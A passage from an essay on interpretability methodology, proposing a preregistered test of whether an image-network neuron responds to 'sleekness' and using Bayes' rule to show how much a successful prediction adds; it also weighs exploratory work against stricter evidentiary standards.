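4. Count a group as firing if at least 35 of its 50 pictures fire the neuron, and as quiet if no more than 15 do. Anything in between is unresolved.
5. Publish the plan with a date, run the pictures through the network, and report every group.

Both accounts predict that the sleek cats and cars will fire the neuron and that the hedgehogs and haystacks won't. If either prediction fails, something is wrong with the pictures, the threshold or both accounts. The other two groups decide between them:

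| | Fluffy cats and boxy cars fire | Fluffy cats and boxy cars are quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Snakes, ferrets and dolphins fire** | Both accounts are too narrow, so look for a broader concept or a shared cue | Sleekness passes |
| **Snakes, ferrets and dolphins are quiet** | The list passes | Both accounts are too broad, and the neuron may need a sleek cat or a sleek car |

If each picture had an even chance of firing the neuron, 35 or more out of 50 would fire it in about one of every 300 attempts. That calculation assumes the pictures are independent, but fifty photographs of snakes would be closer to one observation than to fifty, so the group of other sleek things should include at least ten kinds. Reports should also give the results for fluffy cats and boxy cars separately, because 25 cars and 10 cats would reach the pass mark even if most of the cats did not fire the neuron.

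Running 200 pictures through a network from 2014 is trivial, and finding the pictures might take a day. The list would probably pass on current evidence, but the test would also be a fair one for sleekness, which the optimized pictures haven't provided.

### How much a prediction adds

Bayes' rule shows why the snakes matter more than another hundred cats. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Each row below starts from 28%, the probability from the earlier calculation after a resourceful researcher had found a concept that fits. The example also generously assumes that if the neuron has a unifying concept, the researcher has found it.

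| What happens next | Chance if sleekness is right | Chance if it is wrong | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another hundred cats and cars that fire the neuron are nearly all sleek | 95% | 90% | 29% |
| Snakes fire the neuron, as predicted | 80% | 4% | 89% |
| Snakes don't fire it | 20% | 96% | 8% |
| Snakes turn up among the firing pictures, and the researcher finds a new concept to cover them | 95% | 80% | 32% |

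The odds for the second row are 0.28/0.72, or about 0.4. A successful prediction multiplies them by 80/4 = 20, giving about 8 to 1.

Snakes activate the neuron in both the second row and the last, but the results are 89% and 32%. The date of the prediction matters only because a concept fixed in advance could easily have failed, while a researcher who can choose a new concept afterwards will usually find one that fits.

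The result depends heavily on the 4% chance that snakes would fire the neuron for some other reason. If that chance were 20%, the successful prediction would raise the probability only to 61%. A second success also adds less if it resembles the first. Suppose that after snakes have fired the neuron, ferrets would do so 90% of the time if the sleekness explanation is right and 60% if it is wrong, perhaps because the neuron responds to long bodies. A success with ferrets would then raise the probability only from 89% to 92%. A sports car seen from above, a polished kettle or a dolphin would be a better second test.

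### How much evidence is enough?

There is a good case against demanding all of this every time. Olah and colleagues compare interpretability to early microscopy, which relied largely on observation. In 1839, Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues see value in stating a bold claim clearly even if it may turn out to be false. Their team also found high-low frequency detectors, which they hadn't expected, by examining neurons one at a time.

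The stricter proposals mostly allow for exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) likewise describes analyses beyond a registered plan as desirable because they lead to new ideas. The problem arises when someone reports an idea from exploration as though it had passed a test.

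Strict tests also take time and money. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability claims in five ways, including studies with people. They concede that the full set could be prohibitively expensive for large-scale studies and that pass marks may be arbitrary. *Reproducibility* notes that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have used it generally recommend it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate. Random baselines take little compute, and several of those in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* need no retraining and only a single run of the model.

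A high bar for unifying explanations can also encourage the opposite error, if a neuron's facets are assumed to be unrelated whenever a unifying explanation fails. Rejecting one shared concept, such as sleekness, leaves others open, including ones without a name. The claim that the facets are unrelated should also have to predict which new inputs won't activate the neuron. It is often fair to conclude that the question is unresolved.

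How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what they want to say or do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* distinguishes a feature that predicts sentiment, one that can steer it, and one that the model uses in its own judgement of sentiment. The same distinctions apply to 4e:55. Ten pictures are enough to nickname the neuron "sleek". To claim that sleek things activate it, a researcher needs new facets, hard negatives and a comparison with the list. To claim that the network uses it to represent sleekness, they also need interventions, kept within the neuron's natural range, that have the same kind of effect on cats and on cars.

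The standard should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If people use labels only to decide which neurons to look at first, a label that is wrong half the time wastes some of their time. But a company that wants to show that its translation model doesn't choose gender by profession should have to test the "male" explanation on sentences about female doctors and male nurses before anyone relies on it.
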